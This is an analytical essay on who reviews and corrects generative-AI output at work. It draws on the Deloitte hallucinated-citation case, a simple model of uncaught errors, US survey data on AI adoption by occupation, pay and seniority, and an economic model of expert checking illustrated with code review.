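# Who supervises AI outputs when some occupations use AI far more than others

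## What it means to supervise an AI's output at work

Supervising AI output means reviewing, correcting, approving or rejecting what an AI system produces, whether or not the task is in anyone's job description. It has become ordinary office work with the spread of generative AI, software that creates text, code or images on request. Use of this software ranges from almost universal in some occupations to hardly any in others, so the work of checking its output is also unevenly distributed.

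An analyst at a consulting firm might ask a chatbot to draft a market report. The analyst reads and tidies the draft, then sends it to a manager, who skims it and forwards it to the client. The client's staff use its figures to set next year's budget. If the draft contains an invented figure, any of these people could find it, but quite possibly none of them will, because the analyst expects the manager to check the report, the manager assumes the analyst already has, and the client thinks it has paid for a finished product.

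In July 2025, an Australian government department published a 237-page report by Deloitte's Australian firm on its website. The report cited academic papers that do not exist and included a made-up quote from a court judgment (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University and worked for neither the firm nor the department, raised the alarm. He had noticed a reference to a book he had never heard of, attributed to a law professor at his university but on a subject outside that professor's field. Deloitte agreed to refund its last instalment and disclosed in a revised version that it had used generative AI, but maintained that the findings still stood. The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026) described similar faults in PwC's marketing reports.

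### Four kinds of checker

In practice, whoever checks an AI's output supervises it. The most obvious candidate is the user, who sees every output first and knows what they asked for. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least weekly, and 114 of them described comparing its answers with outside sources. One, a nurse, had ChatGPT write a pamphlet for newly diagnosed diabetic patients and then checked it against the hospital's guidelines.

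Instead, a colleague or manager may check the output at a later stage. In September 2023, Norway's largest newspaper, VG, ran an AI-written summary that said the footballer Erling Haaland had been shot, when he had only posed for a photographer. Trattner (2026) adds in *AI Didn’t Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking* that an editor now reads every such summary before publication at the Norwegian papers he works with. An editor or manager brings a fresh eye, but often doesn't see the prompt or the sources, and may not know which paragraphs a machine wrote.

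Some employers hire people to check AI output. A familiar example is a translator who only corrects machine translations and doesn't translate anything from scratch.

The last person who can check the output is its recipient, meaning the client, patient, student or reader who relies on it. Recipients usually know least about how it was made, though occasionally one knows the subject better than everyone who handled it earlier, as Rudge did. The check can also fall to recipients without anyone consciously deciding that it should. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written study materials in a university course, notes that institutional policy rarely settles who checks the output. It favours giving the job to a named tutor rather than the students, and calls for the tutor's hours to be counted, since otherwise checking becomes unpaid work for teachers on insecure contracts.

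### The official supervisor and the actual one

An organisation may name a supervisor who does little supervising. The European Union's AI Act defines the official role most explicitly. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, the European Commission's *Article 14* refers to "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned". These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The duty does not apply yet. An annotated copy of *Article 14* gives starting dates of December 2027 and August 2028, depending on the type of system. The duty would not cover an ordinary market report in any case.

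Assigning someone to check an AI's output does not ensure that the output is supervised. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper that classifies the ways people take part in automated decisions, holds that clicking "approve" on every output without real judgement does not make someone an overseer. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in software built on language models, distinguishes ceremonial review, a formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and reasoning. It warns that substantive review becomes ceremonial when reviewers have too much to read or the text is fluent enough. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human control but lack its substance. It proposes testing whether reviewers can actually change outcomes, for instance by using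 records of how often and how well they override the system.

People can also check AI output without having a job title that says so. One worker in Lee and colleagues' survey wrote marketing campaigns with ChatGPT and left verification to "another part of the team". Only 11 of the 319 workers surveyed explained a lack of scrutiny by saying it was not their job, so this attitude may be uncommon, or people may rarely admit to it. Most adoption surveys would count this worker as an AI user but record nothing about the colleagues who did the checking, so researchers usually have to infer who supervises AI.

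### What checking involves and what it costs

In a complete check, the analyst reads the report and opens the filings behind it, notices a figure in the report that is not in the filings, corrects it, and takes responsibility for the result. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight in a similar way and uses a radiologist as its example. The radiologist spots a false positive in the AI's reading of a scan, judges whether it endangers the patient, decides to override it, and changes the report. Higher up, a committee may restrict the tool to certain groups of patients.

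Supervising an AI's output involves checking it, correcting it and taking responsibility for it, but a person can easily do one of these without the others. A manager may take responsibility for a report by signing it unread, and a client who notices a wrong figure may have no means of correcting it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) also starts from the observation that a worker can hand the execution of a task to AI while a human remains responsible for it.

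Checking an AI's work can take much longer than producing it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on real tasks from 44 occupations, reports that experienced professionals needed 404 minutes on average to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5 model took only a few minutes per task, about 90 times faster than the professional, but experts preferred its work to a human's only 39% of the time. If a professional reviews each attempt and redoes the ones that fall short, the expected time per task is 109 minutes of review plus 61% of 404 minutes, or about 355 minutes, plus a few minutes for the model. That is only about 1.12 times faster than the professional working alone.

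Newer models fail less often, which reduces the time spent redoing their work, but fewer failures don't by themselves shorten the 109 minutes of review. Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that if review still takes that long, even a model that never needed a redo could make the work at most 3.6 times faster. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI, because supervisors also review human work and Patwardhan and colleagues did not count that time.

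How long a check takes depends heavily on who does it. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, point out that an expert may assess in minutes a claim that would take a novice days. The length of the text is a poor guide, because one short sentence can introduce an assumption that takes days to investigate. In Huang and colleagues' mathematical model, the first minutes of checking catch the glaring errors, while deeper checks mean recomputing results or consulting a specialist, so each further error takes more effort to find. A worker who puts in that effort but bears only part of the damage from missed errors may rationally stop early. Lawyers who mislead a court face discipline, and Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that their duty to verify often cancels most of what AI saves.

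Skipping checks looks productive if only time is measured. Lijo imagines two analysts with the same AI draft of a brief that takes ninety minutes to write by hand. One compares the draft with the company filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six, but whoever later runs into the two wrong figures has to deal with them.

### Counting the errors that get through

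An uncaught error is a wrong output that passes every check and reaches someone who relies on it. The expected number depends on four quantities:

uncaught errors = outputs × error rate × (1 − share checked × detection rate)

The number of wrong outputs is the number of outputs times the error rate. The share checked is the fraction of outputs that someone examines, and the detection rate is the fraction of examined wrong outputs that the checker notices are wrong. Multiplying the share checked by the detection rate gives the fraction of wrong outputs caught.

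Suppose a department produces 1,000 outputs and 50 of them (5%) are wrong. Its staff check 60% of the outputs and notice 70% of the errors in those they check. They catch 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the errors, or 21, and miss the other 29. These numbers and those in the other rows below are invented.

| Case | Outputs | Error rate | Share checked | Detection rate | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
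| Starting case | 1,000 | 5% | 60% | 70% | 29 |
| Nobody checks | 1,000 | 5% | 0% | n/a | 50 |
| Output doubles, checking keeps pace | 2,000 | 5% | 60% | 70% | 58 |
| Output doubles, still 600 checks | 2,000 | 5% | 30% | 70% | 79 |
| A specialist sees few outputs | 1,000 | 5% | 30% | 80% | 38 |
| Users see most outputs, notice less | 1,000 | 5% | 90% | 40% | 32 |

Adoption affects the first term, because the more an occupation uses AI, the more outputs it has that could be wrong. The choice of checker affects the last two. In the table, the specialist has twice the users' detection rate but still lets more errors through, because the specialist checks so few outputs. Different numbers could reverse that result. Adoption can also affect the later terms indirectly when output grows but checking hours do not, as in the row with 600 checks.

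The formula assumes that checked and unchecked outputs are equally likely to be wrong, and that checkers properly fix whatever errors they notice. A checker who has a good sense of which outputs look suspicious will do better than the formula predicts, but needs some signal to judge by. In the tests in *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI in regulated firms, reviewers had to read 100% of a tool's output when it gave no sign of its confidence, and 49% when it was made to cite sources and state its confidence.

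When one of the four quantities changes, others change too. Lijo models a worker who weighs the minutes spent checking against the damage an error would do. In his example, it takes an average of five minutes to find an existing error, ten to repair it, and 600 for someone downstream to undo one that was missed. Checking is worth the time only if the AI is wrong in more than about 0.85% of cases. Above that threshold, a worker who knows the true error rate misses errors in about 0.85% of cases, whether the AI is wrong in 5% or 20% of them. With the more accurate AI, the worker checks for about nine minutes instead of sixteen. The exact result depends on an assumed curve for how quickly people find errors, but it is a good reason not to expect a more accurate model to automatically lead to fewer uncaught errors.

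Measured values for the last two terms are scarce. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered a question on checking said they checked at least some of the time. The formula needs the share of outputs that are checked, which can't be read from this figure because someone who checks one answer in twenty could truthfully be among the 75%.

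Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer when one's own judgement or the evidence points elsewhere, affects how often people catch errors in AI output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it from older automated systems: people overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they act on its advice when the advice is wrong. An analyst who half-remembers the correct sales figure but keeps the chatbot's wrong one is showing the second form.

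Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice, or the failure to acquire it at all. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, uses the word only for the loss, which it attributes to the combined effect of many individually reasonable acts of delegation. *Brainrot* (2026) adds that AI help can hinder people from learning new skills. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) stresses that the field evidence for lost skills is still thin and disputed. If the effect is real, it lowers the detection rate over years, while automation bias can lower it on the first day.

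### Four answers to who checks

One view is that experienced specialists and managers check AI output, because only they can recognise a subtle mistake. Another is that each user checks the output they asked for, because they are the only person certain to see it. A third is that employers pass the checking down to lower-paid workers, because reading a draft seems simpler than writing one. A fourth is that nobody checks much of the output, or that software does.

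Their disagreement depends on three questions. The first is whether reviewers catch the errors, which experiments can measure directly. The second is whether reviewers keep the skill to do so once AI does the work they learned on, and whether newcomers ever acquire it. The third is who bears the consequences of the errors they miss. A consulting firm can refund its fee, but by then the client may have spent a year working to a budget based on the wrong figure.

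## Which workers use AI, by occupation, pay and education

AI output first reaches the people who asked for it, so working out who checks it starts with who uses AI. The most detailed US figures come from *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which found that 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026. The share was 33% in August 2024, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's summary of the research, also titled *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). Use varied widely by occupation. Over the year to May 2026, 87.3% of computer and information research scientists used generative AI at work, compared with 5.3% of animal caretakers.

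### How the survey measured AI use

The figures come from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 that has run since 2020. Each wave surveys about 5,000 people from a commercial panel of some 15 million members. The panel is not a random sample of the population, so Bick and colleagues weight the answers to match official statistics on age, education, household income, occupation and other characteristics. The results for individual occupations and tasks pool four waves, from August 2025 to May 2026, and cover nearly 14,000 workers. AI adoption rose throughout that period, so the pooled rates are probably a little below the current ones.

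O*NET, a database of occupations sponsored by the US Labor Department, lists about 2,000 detailed work activities, too many to ask every worker about. The economists therefore asked each worker for a job title, matched it to a standard occupation, and showed the worker the ten most important activities for that occupation. Workers ticked the ones they perform, 4.7 on average, and those who used AI also ticked the activities it regularly helps them with. The adoption rate for a task is the share of the people performing it who use AI for it, so an accountant who never writes reports isn't counted in the rate for report-writing.

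The method leaves out tasks beyond the top ten, and it gives a task that fills half the week the same weight as one that takes ten minutes. Its results were still consistent across waves. When the economists compared the November 2025 wave with the other three, adoption rates had a correlation of about 0.8 by occupation and about 0.75 by task.

### The occupations that use AI most and least

Workers in computing jobs are among the most likely to use generative AI at work, including 85.4% of information security analysts and 78.8% of software developers. Several occupations that involve little or no programming have similar rates, including public relations specialists (80.4%), chief executives (79.7%) and personal financial advisors (79.7%). Janitors (13.8%), fast food workers (11.3%), licensed practical nurses (10.4%) and receptionists (7.6%) are among the least likely to use it.

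AI use varies across tasks in a similar way. Workers use AI most to read documents for technical information (61.3% of those who do this task) and to prepare research reports (60.7%). Nobody in the sample reported using it to drive trucks or collect specimens from patients.

The two most popular uses are both hard to supervise. Properly checking an AI summary of a technical document requires reading the document, which is usually what people wanted to avoid by asking for a summary. A research report goes to people who may never see its sources, like the client in the consulting example.

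### Why clerical workers use AI less than predicted

Before researchers had good data on AI use, they relied on exposure scores, which predict how far AI could help with an occupation's tasks. Eloundou and three co-authors published a widely used set in 2024, which rates whether a language model could at least double a worker's productivity in each task. Bick and colleagues fitted a line relating these scores to the adoption rates they had measured. An occupation's "predicted" rate is the height of that line at its score, not a forecast made in advance. A prediction of 61.0% therefore means that, given how use generally rises with exposure, we would expect about 61% of the occupation's workers to use AI.

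The table compares measured and predicted use for some of the occupations with the largest gaps.

| Occupation | Use generative AI at work | Predicted from exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and information research scientists | 87.3% | 55.1% |
| Chief executives | 79.7% | 52.4% |
| Special education teachers | 70.9% | 38.6% |
| Construction equipment operators | 60.7% | 19.5% |
| Insurance claims and policy clerks | 34.4% | 61.0% |
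| Customer service representatives | 30.1% | 61.0% |
| Data entry keyers | 26.7% | 56.1% |
| Bank tellers | 18.1% | 51.8% |
| Medical secretaries | 16.8% | 61.0% |
| Receptionists | 7.6% | 54.0% |

The scores predict adoption fairly well, accounting for about half of the variation between occupations. Their largest overestimates are mostly for clerical jobs. Some of the large underestimates may be noise, because the economists included occupations with as few as 20 respondents. With a sample that small, a rate of 60% has a margin of error of roughly 21 percentage points.

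To explain the gaps, the economists use a simple model in which a worker adopts AI for a task when

productivity gain > task barrier + worker barrier + remainder

The task barrier is the same for everyone who does the task. It is high when, for example, a manager doesn't want confidential records entered into a chatbot. The worker barrier covers a person's own skills, beliefs and experience. The remainder depends on the combination of worker and task, since one person may find AI easier to use for coding and another for brainstorming.

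Clerical workers may face high barriers to using AI. They handle private data under compliance rules and follow standardised procedures, and they may also have weaker technical skills or little to gain from working faster. Chief executives and equipment repairers have more freedom to decide how they work. This explanation is plausible, but the survey did not measure these barriers. The need to check AI output could be another barrier. A medical secretary who has to compare every AI-drafted letter with the patient's file may save too little time to make the draft worth using.

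Customer service can also involve a lot of AI even though few representatives use it. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, reports that customer service tasks such as answering payment and billing questions are common in the traffic from businesses that connect their own software to Claude. Such a system can answer a customer without any representative requesting or reading the answer, so a survey of workers would not capture this use.

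### Widespread but shallow adoption

Bick and colleagues call current adoption "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but the share exceeds 70% in only about one occupation in six. No task has an adoption rate above 70%, and fewer than 3% of tasks have a rate above 50%. Even in occupations where almost everyone uses AI, people use it for different parts of the job.

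A worker's occupation explains only 17.6% of the variation in whether that worker uses AI, even though the share of workers who use it ranges from 5% to 87% across occupations. Most occupations are somewhere in the middle, with both users and non-users. In an occupation where half the workers use AI, guessing from occupation whether someone uses it is no better than a coin toss. The differences between occupations are still large, since by a rough calculation 17.6% corresponds to a typical gap of about 21 percentage points between an occupation's rate and the national average.

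A worker's general tendency to use AI matters more than the task or the worker's demographics. When the economists tried to predict whether a worker uses AI for a particular task, the task alone explained 11.2% of the variation. Adding education, race, sex and age raised this to only 12.7%. Adding each person's general tendency to use AI raised it to 44.0%.

Part of that tendency may come from practice. AI users who had already been using it six months earlier used it for 0.43 more tasks than newer users with similar jobs. Early users may be keener, so the economists also tried to isolate the effect of experience. They predicted how much each worker would use AI for their other tasks from how often everyone else uses AI for those tasks. By this method, a ten-point increase in a worker's use of AI for other tasks raises the chance that they use it for a given task by 5.4 to 7.0 points. The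 estimate would be too high if keen workers tended to get the tasks that suit AI, which is quite possible in offices where people choose some of their own work.

Users and non-users of AI often do the same job side by side, so a non-user may review AI-assisted work. If 40% of the workers in an occupation use AI and pass their drafts to a randomly chosen colleague for review, 60% of the AI-assisted drafts go to someone who doesn't use AI. Real handovers are not random, and enthusiasts may well end up in the same teams, so an occupation's adoption rate is not enough to tell whether its reviewers use AI. A colleague who has never used a chatbot might not know that it can invent a convincing reference, but might also read the draft more sceptically.

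### Few people who check documents use AI to do it

Checking materials or documents for accuracy or compliance is a task in the survey that comes especially close to supervision. Only 7.9% of workers who do this task use generative AI for it, although the exposure scores predict 27.6%. By comparison, 50.1% of those who research laws, precedents and other legal data use AI for that research.

The Washington Center for Equitable Growth summary suggests that privacy rules and the consequences of errors limit people's use of AI. Both explanations are reasonable, since documents that need a compliance check often contain information that should not leave the organisation, and a person whose job is to find mistakes has a good reason to avoid a tool that makes them.

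The survey asked whether AI helps with checking documents, not who or what wrote them, so the 7.9% does not show how common it is to check AI output. The task covers checking of every kind, and could include a clerk who compares an invoice with an order form as well as an editor who reads an article drafted by a chatbot. An editor who spends all day correcting AI drafts by hand would count as someone who does not use AI for this task.

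Workers also do much of their checking of AI output as part of other tasks. An analyst who asks for a draft report and then corrects its figures would probably tick "prepare research reports" and never see a separate item for checking. Similarly, Bick and colleagues note that only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists editing as a task, though far more people edit as part of writing reports, contracts or research papers.

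The figure supports only the narrower claim that, where document checking is a recognised part of the job, people still do most of it without knowingly using generative AI. The survey does not show whether the documents they check increasingly come from AI.

### Education, income and country

For *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) ran a separate survey of about 25,100 Americans in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. In the December 2024 wave, use of generative AI at work rose steeply with education. Nearly 50% of workers with a graduate degree used it, compared with 37% of those whose highest qualification was a college degree and roughly 20% of those with a high school diploma or some college.

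They also found that use rose from about 20% among people with incomes below $50,000 to nearly 50% among those above $200,000. The paper describes these amounts as workers' earnings, but respondents reported their total household income, so a poorly paid care assistant married to a surgeon would be in the top group. The figures are only an approximate guide to pay.

The education figures are also two years old. Overall use has grown considerably since then, so the level of use in each group has almost certainly changed, though the groups may still rank in the same order.

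Hartley and colleagues found this gradient by comparing all graduates with all non-graduates, who mostly do different jobs. Bick and colleagues compared people who do the same task and found that education and other personal characteristics add almost nothing to predictions of AI use. If both are right, the education gap comes largely from the work that people with degrees do, and a graduate and a non-graduate preparing the same report are about equally likely to use AI for it. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, reports for the polling company Gallup that employees who use AI are more likely to already hold quality jobs, which fits this explanation.

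Hartley and colleagues surveyed a different panel of respondents but also found that office and administrative workers use AI less than their exposure scores imply. They found that managers use it more than their scores imply, and suggest legal restrictions, workplace norms and personal preferences as reasons for these gaps.

Outside the United States, the share of workers who use generative AI at work varies by country. In the same team's 2025 surveys, it was below 25% in Italy, Canada and Japan, and about 40% or more in Ireland, the United Kingdom and Australia. For Germany, Lindenlaub and three colleagues (2026) linked a representative 2024 survey to administrative records. According to Bick and colleagues' summary of the study, exposure scores also predict adoption only moderately well across German occupations. Lindenlaub's team attributes the gaps between exposure and adoption to comparative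 advantage. People in a highly exposed occupation may still do the work themselves if they remain better at it than the AI, or if the AI is costly to use.

### Managers use AI more than their staff

AI use also rises with seniority. According to Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity*, 51% of leaders in US organisations used AI at least a few times a week in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 36% of managers and 26% of individual contributors (employees who manage nobody). In 2023 the shares were 17%, 15% and 9%, so the gap between leaders and individual contributors has grown from 8 to 25 percentage points. In late 2025, Gallup found that 69% of leaders, 55% of managers and 40% of individual contributors used AI at all. Gallup attributes part of the difference to leaders being more likely to have office jobs, where AI tools are easier to apply.

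Senior people may review what junior staff produce with AI, but in these figures they are also the heaviest users, so somebody else may need to check their AI output. Their subordinates see much of it but may hesitate to correct the boss. However, a manager who uses AI every week may have a better idea of where it tends to go wrong.

Many employees don't know whether their employer uses AI. Kemp, in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, reports that 47% of US employees said in the second quarter of 2026 that their organisation had integrated AI tools, while one in five were unsure. Gallup's figures for the third quarter of 2025, reported by HR Grapevine (2025), show that 26% of individual contributors did not know, compared with 16% of managers and 7% of leaders. Employees who don't know whether their organisation uses AI are unlikely to know which of the documents they handle came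 from it.

Employers may not know how their staff use AI either. In a March 2026 survey by Ipsos (2026) and the research group Epoch AI, 373 people who used AI for work said who provided it. Of these, 33% used a service that their employer paid for or provided, 11% used both an employer's service and a personal one, and 50% used only their own subscription or a free version. An employer can set rules for its own tools and record how staff use them, but it is much less able to do so when an employee pastes a client's figures into a free chatbot and copies the answer into a report.

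Among employed people who used AI, Epoch AI found that 76% of those with an employer's subscription used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58% of those who paid for their own subscription and 38% of those on free versions. Employers may encourage use by paying for tools, but they may also buy tools for employees who already want them. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

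It is hard to say which occupations get AI tools from their employers. In July 2026 Epoch AI asked 469 people who had used AI for work in the previous week about this, and split the answers into five broad groups. Each group had between 49 and 207 people, so the results can show large differences but not precise levels.

The same July survey covered 1,106 employed adults in all and asked about ten common tasks. In Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), AI use ranges from 25% of the workers who maintain records to 57% of those who design computer systems or software. One worker in five said AI now did all or nearly all of some task that they or their team had previously given to a colleague or contractor. The colleague would presumably have checked the work before returning it, so when AI does the task instead, that check is lost unless someone else does it.

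### Wages and the limits of chat logs

AI companies can see how people use their products without asking them. The companies classify samples of conversations by task, match each task to an occupation and look up that occupation's average wage. Using this method, Anthropic estimated that the average value of the work done in its Claude chat service fell from $49.30 an hour in November 2025 to $47.90 in February 2026.

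The company attributes the change mostly to people asking more simple factual questions, for example about sports results and the weather, and to programmers moving their work from the chat service to other channels. Neither requires any new user to have a lower-paid job, so the change does not by itself show that AI was spreading to lower-paid workers. Anthropic later reported that its most recent users bring tasks that command lower wages, but this finding also describes the tasks, not the users' pay.

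That report also compared conversations by the wage level of the matched occupation. Those in the top third had 1.53 times as many user turns as those in the bottom third, and Claude produced 1.34 times as much text per turn. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people stay involved in the most valuable work. Some of the extra turns are probably supervision, such as asking Claude to correct a mistake. But a new request, such as "now add a chart", also counts as a turn, even if the user hasn't checked the earlier output.

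The number of turns also depends on the product. A typical conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 exchanges in Anthropic's chat and office products, while a typical session that produces one in Claude Code, its tool for programmers, contains a single human instruction. These counts don't measure how carefully the user reads the finished article, if at all.

The main difficulty in measuring AI use by occupation is that a conversation rarely reveals the user's job. Anthropic says it cannot conclusively identify its users' occupations. When it surveyed about 9,700 regular users and linked their answers to their usage, managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Managers evidently use Claude for much besides managing, and a classifier that sees only the task would assign most of their conversations to other occupations. OpenAI has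 found the same on a larger scale. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) estimates that 43.5% of ChatGPT messages about occupation-specific work concern tasks that traditionally belong to an occupation other than the user's.

The task labels can also point to the wrong occupation. Bick and colleagues give the example of an economics professor who asks a chatbot to help analyse data for a research project. O*NET classes this as researching topics in one's area of expertise. A classifier without information about the user's job will probably label it as data analysis, which O*NET lists for other occupations. Generic labels like this account for a large share of the logs. In OpenAI's data, 15.1% of use counts as editing written materials, compared with 0.1% in the economists' survey.

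Even with perfect labels, a task's share of all conversations would not reveal how many workers use AI for it. That share depends on three quantities:

share of conversations = (workers doing the task × adoption rate × conversations per user) ÷ all conversations

If 90 of 100 editors used AI and had one conversation each, and 300 of 1,000 planners used it and had ten each, the logs would contain 90 conversations about editing and 3,000 about planning. Planning would look about 33 times as important, although editors would be three times as likely to use AI. People who never use AI, who might be the ones checking the results, do not appear in the logs.

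### What adoption surveys leave out

The measured share of workers who use AI can depend on how the question is worded. In September 2025, 21% of US workers told the Pew Research Center that at least some of their work was done with AI. At the end of that year, Hartley and colleagues put the share who used generative AI for their jobs in the mid-to-high 30s. By the second quarter of 2026, according to Kemp, 52% used AI in their role, but only 15% did so daily. Some of the increase reflects real growth, but the questions also differ. Someone who asks a chatbot for a better word twice a month uses AI for their job, but might not say that any of their work is done with AI.

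None of these surveys shows who checks AI output. Hartley and colleagues asked AI users how they had used it for their most recent task. One possible answer was that AI had checked the task for them, but none was that they had checked the AI's work. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), frequent users report spending less time on searching and writing, but most notice no change in mental effort. Some may have replaced the effort of writing with the effort of checking, and others may do little of either. Epoch AI came closer by asking how heavily workers edited AI output, but a worker can check an answer thoroughly, find it correct and change nothing.

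Surveys also miss AI that people don't recognise. Bick and colleagues treat their estimates as a lower bound, because respondents may not think of automatic writing suggestions as generative AI. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) defined an "AI service" for respondents as a consumer-facing product such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, which would exclude a specialised system built into a hospital's or insurer's own software. Consumer products are also increasingly built into other programs, and Ipsos found that 61% of Copilot users reach it within software such as Word, Excel or Teams. People who don't realise that a sentence came from AI have no particular reason to check it as AI output.

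Finally, adoption surveys count people who use AI but not those who only receive its output. A doctor might use AI to draft a patient's care instructions and pass them to a licensed practical nurse, who notices that a dose looks too high and phones the doctor. The nurse has supervised an AI's output, perhaps without knowing it, but would still count among the 89.6% of licensed practical nurses who do not use AI at work.

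## The view that experienced specialists and managers do the checking

The nurse in the last example could question the dose because nurses know roughly how much of a drug a patient should get. It takes a pharmacist or an experienced doctor to notice that a normal-looking dose is wrong for one patient's kidneys. The case for senior checkers rests on the same reasoning, that only someone who could do the work can reliably judge it. On this view, as AI takes over more of the work, the checking moves up to an organisation's most experienced and best-paid people.

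AI makes this argument stronger because its mistakes are often hard to see. A chatbot writes a wrong paragraph as smoothly as a right one, so readers can no longer rely on clumsy writing to spot errors and have to know the subject. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) includes an interview with a developer who had seen such a mistake in an email product. An AI-written change fixed the reported problem but introduced a fault in the way almost everyone views their mail. The team noticed the fault only after accepting the change.

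Still, some errors are easy to find without expertise. Rudge recognised the false reference in Deloitte's report because he knew the field, but a trainee with a library catalogue could have found it by looking up every title. Seniority matters most for errors that nobody can look up, such as an unrealistic assumption or a legal argument that is sound in general but doesn't fit the case.

### The knowledge-hierarchy model

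Economists have a standard model of why organisations put their most knowledgeable people at the top. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, considers workplaces where it is hard to match a problem with someone who can solve it. The natural arrangement is for production workers to learn to solve the common or easy problems and pass the rest to specialists.

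Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a simple version of this model. Each worker spends one unit of time on one problem, and problems vary randomly in difficulty. A worker can solve a share *z* of problems alone and refers the others to an expert. Each referral takes up an amount *h* of the expert's time, whether or not the expert knows the answer. An expert with one unit of time can then support *n* workers, where

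h × n × (1 − z) = 1, so n = 1 ÷ (h × (1 − z))

Suppose workers solve 80% of their problems and refer the rest to an expert, who spends 0.1 units of time on each referral. The average worker then uses 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 units of the expert's time, so one expert can support 50 workers. If training raises the share that workers solve to 90%, the expert can support 100. Economists call this arrangement management by exception, and it frees the expert from routine work.

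The arrangement works only if workers know when they are stuck. In the model, a worker who faces a problem that is too hard produces nothing until the expert helps. But an AI that can't solve a problem often gives an answer anyway, and the wrong answer looks like a right one. If neither the AI nor its user flags the errors, the expert has to inspect every answer. The table shows how much this reduces the number of workers one expert can cover.

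| What the expert does | Expert time per worker | Workers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Answers referrals (20% of problems) | 0.02 | 50 |
| Inspects everything, at 0.1 per output | 0.10 | 10 |
| Inspects everything, and each inspection takes half as long | 0.05 | 20 |
| Inspects everything, and AI doubles each worker's output | 0.20 | 5 |

The expert could instead keep all 50 workers and inspect only a sample. The expert would have time to check a fifth of the output, so a random sample would miss at least 80% of the errors on average. With referrals, the expert spends the same amount of time on exactly the fifth of problems that need it.

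Reviewers have long used informal cues to decide what to check closely, and AI makes some of them less useful. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues used to review changes less rigorously when they came from people who typically write working code. Now he gives every change the scrutiny he would give an intern's, because he can't tell how much of it the author wrote or understood. DORA's *Balancing AI tensions*, from Google's research programme on software delivery, also describes how an author can generate a huge change in little time while the reviewer is still expected to audit every line.

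### What the model predicts about AI

Ide and Talamàs add AI to the model as a supply of artificial workers who all have the same level of knowledge. The result depends on that level. If the AI knows about as much as ordinary workers do, the most knowledgeable people switch to supporting AI that does routine work. The remaining human workers then need someone else to help them, so the best of them become problem-solvers too. In this case, checking is done by the most knowledgeable people and by some who used to do the work themselves.

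IKEA's customer service roughly fits this prediction. According to Trattner, by summer 2026 the company's chatbot was handling nearly three-quarters of the customers who used it. IKEA had retrained its 8,500 call-centre workers to take the difficult cases and to sell interior design by video. However, these workers were never senior staff, and they only see the cases that the chatbot or the customer recognises as unresolved, so a customer who believes a wrong answer and closes the chat never reaches them.

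If the AI matches the experts' knowledge, the model instead predicts that the least knowledgeable workers will take their questions to the AI and the less capable experts will return to routine work. The most knowledgeable people will still use AI for routine tasks, but there will be less need for a layer of human specialists beneath them. The model therefore supports the case for senior checkers mainly where AI is still clearly worse than the specialists.

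Both versions assume that people's knowledge can be ranked, so that an expert knows everything a junior knows and more. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption and allows for humans and machines knowing different things. Together they can solve problems that neither could solve alone, but neither is superior overall. Colleagues can differ in the same way. A senior engineer who has spent ten years on a company's payment system may be worse than a recent graduate at judging AI-written code in a newer programming language.

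### Code review by senior developers

Software projects are a good test of this view because they keep records of who checked what. Programmers propose changes to shared code through pull requests, which are meant for others to review before the changes become part of the product. In open-source projects, which publish their code and accept contributions from outsiders, a small group of experienced core contributors does much of this reviewing.

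In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025), Xu, Medappa and colleagues studied Microsoft's open-source projects from July 2020 to July 2022, about a year before and after the first preview of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. They compared contributors who worked in the five programming languages the preview officially supported, including Python and JavaScript, with contributors who worked in other languages, such as Java and C. They defined core contributors as the quarter who had made the most changes before the preview.

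After the preview, core contributors reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer code changes of their own, while the least active contributors made 43.5% more changes. Pull requests also needed 2.4% more rework after submission. We would expect this if AI helps less experienced people produce more and leaves experienced people to check it. The increase in reviewing was modest, however, at about 11 more pull requests a year for the average core contributor, who had previously reviewed 166.

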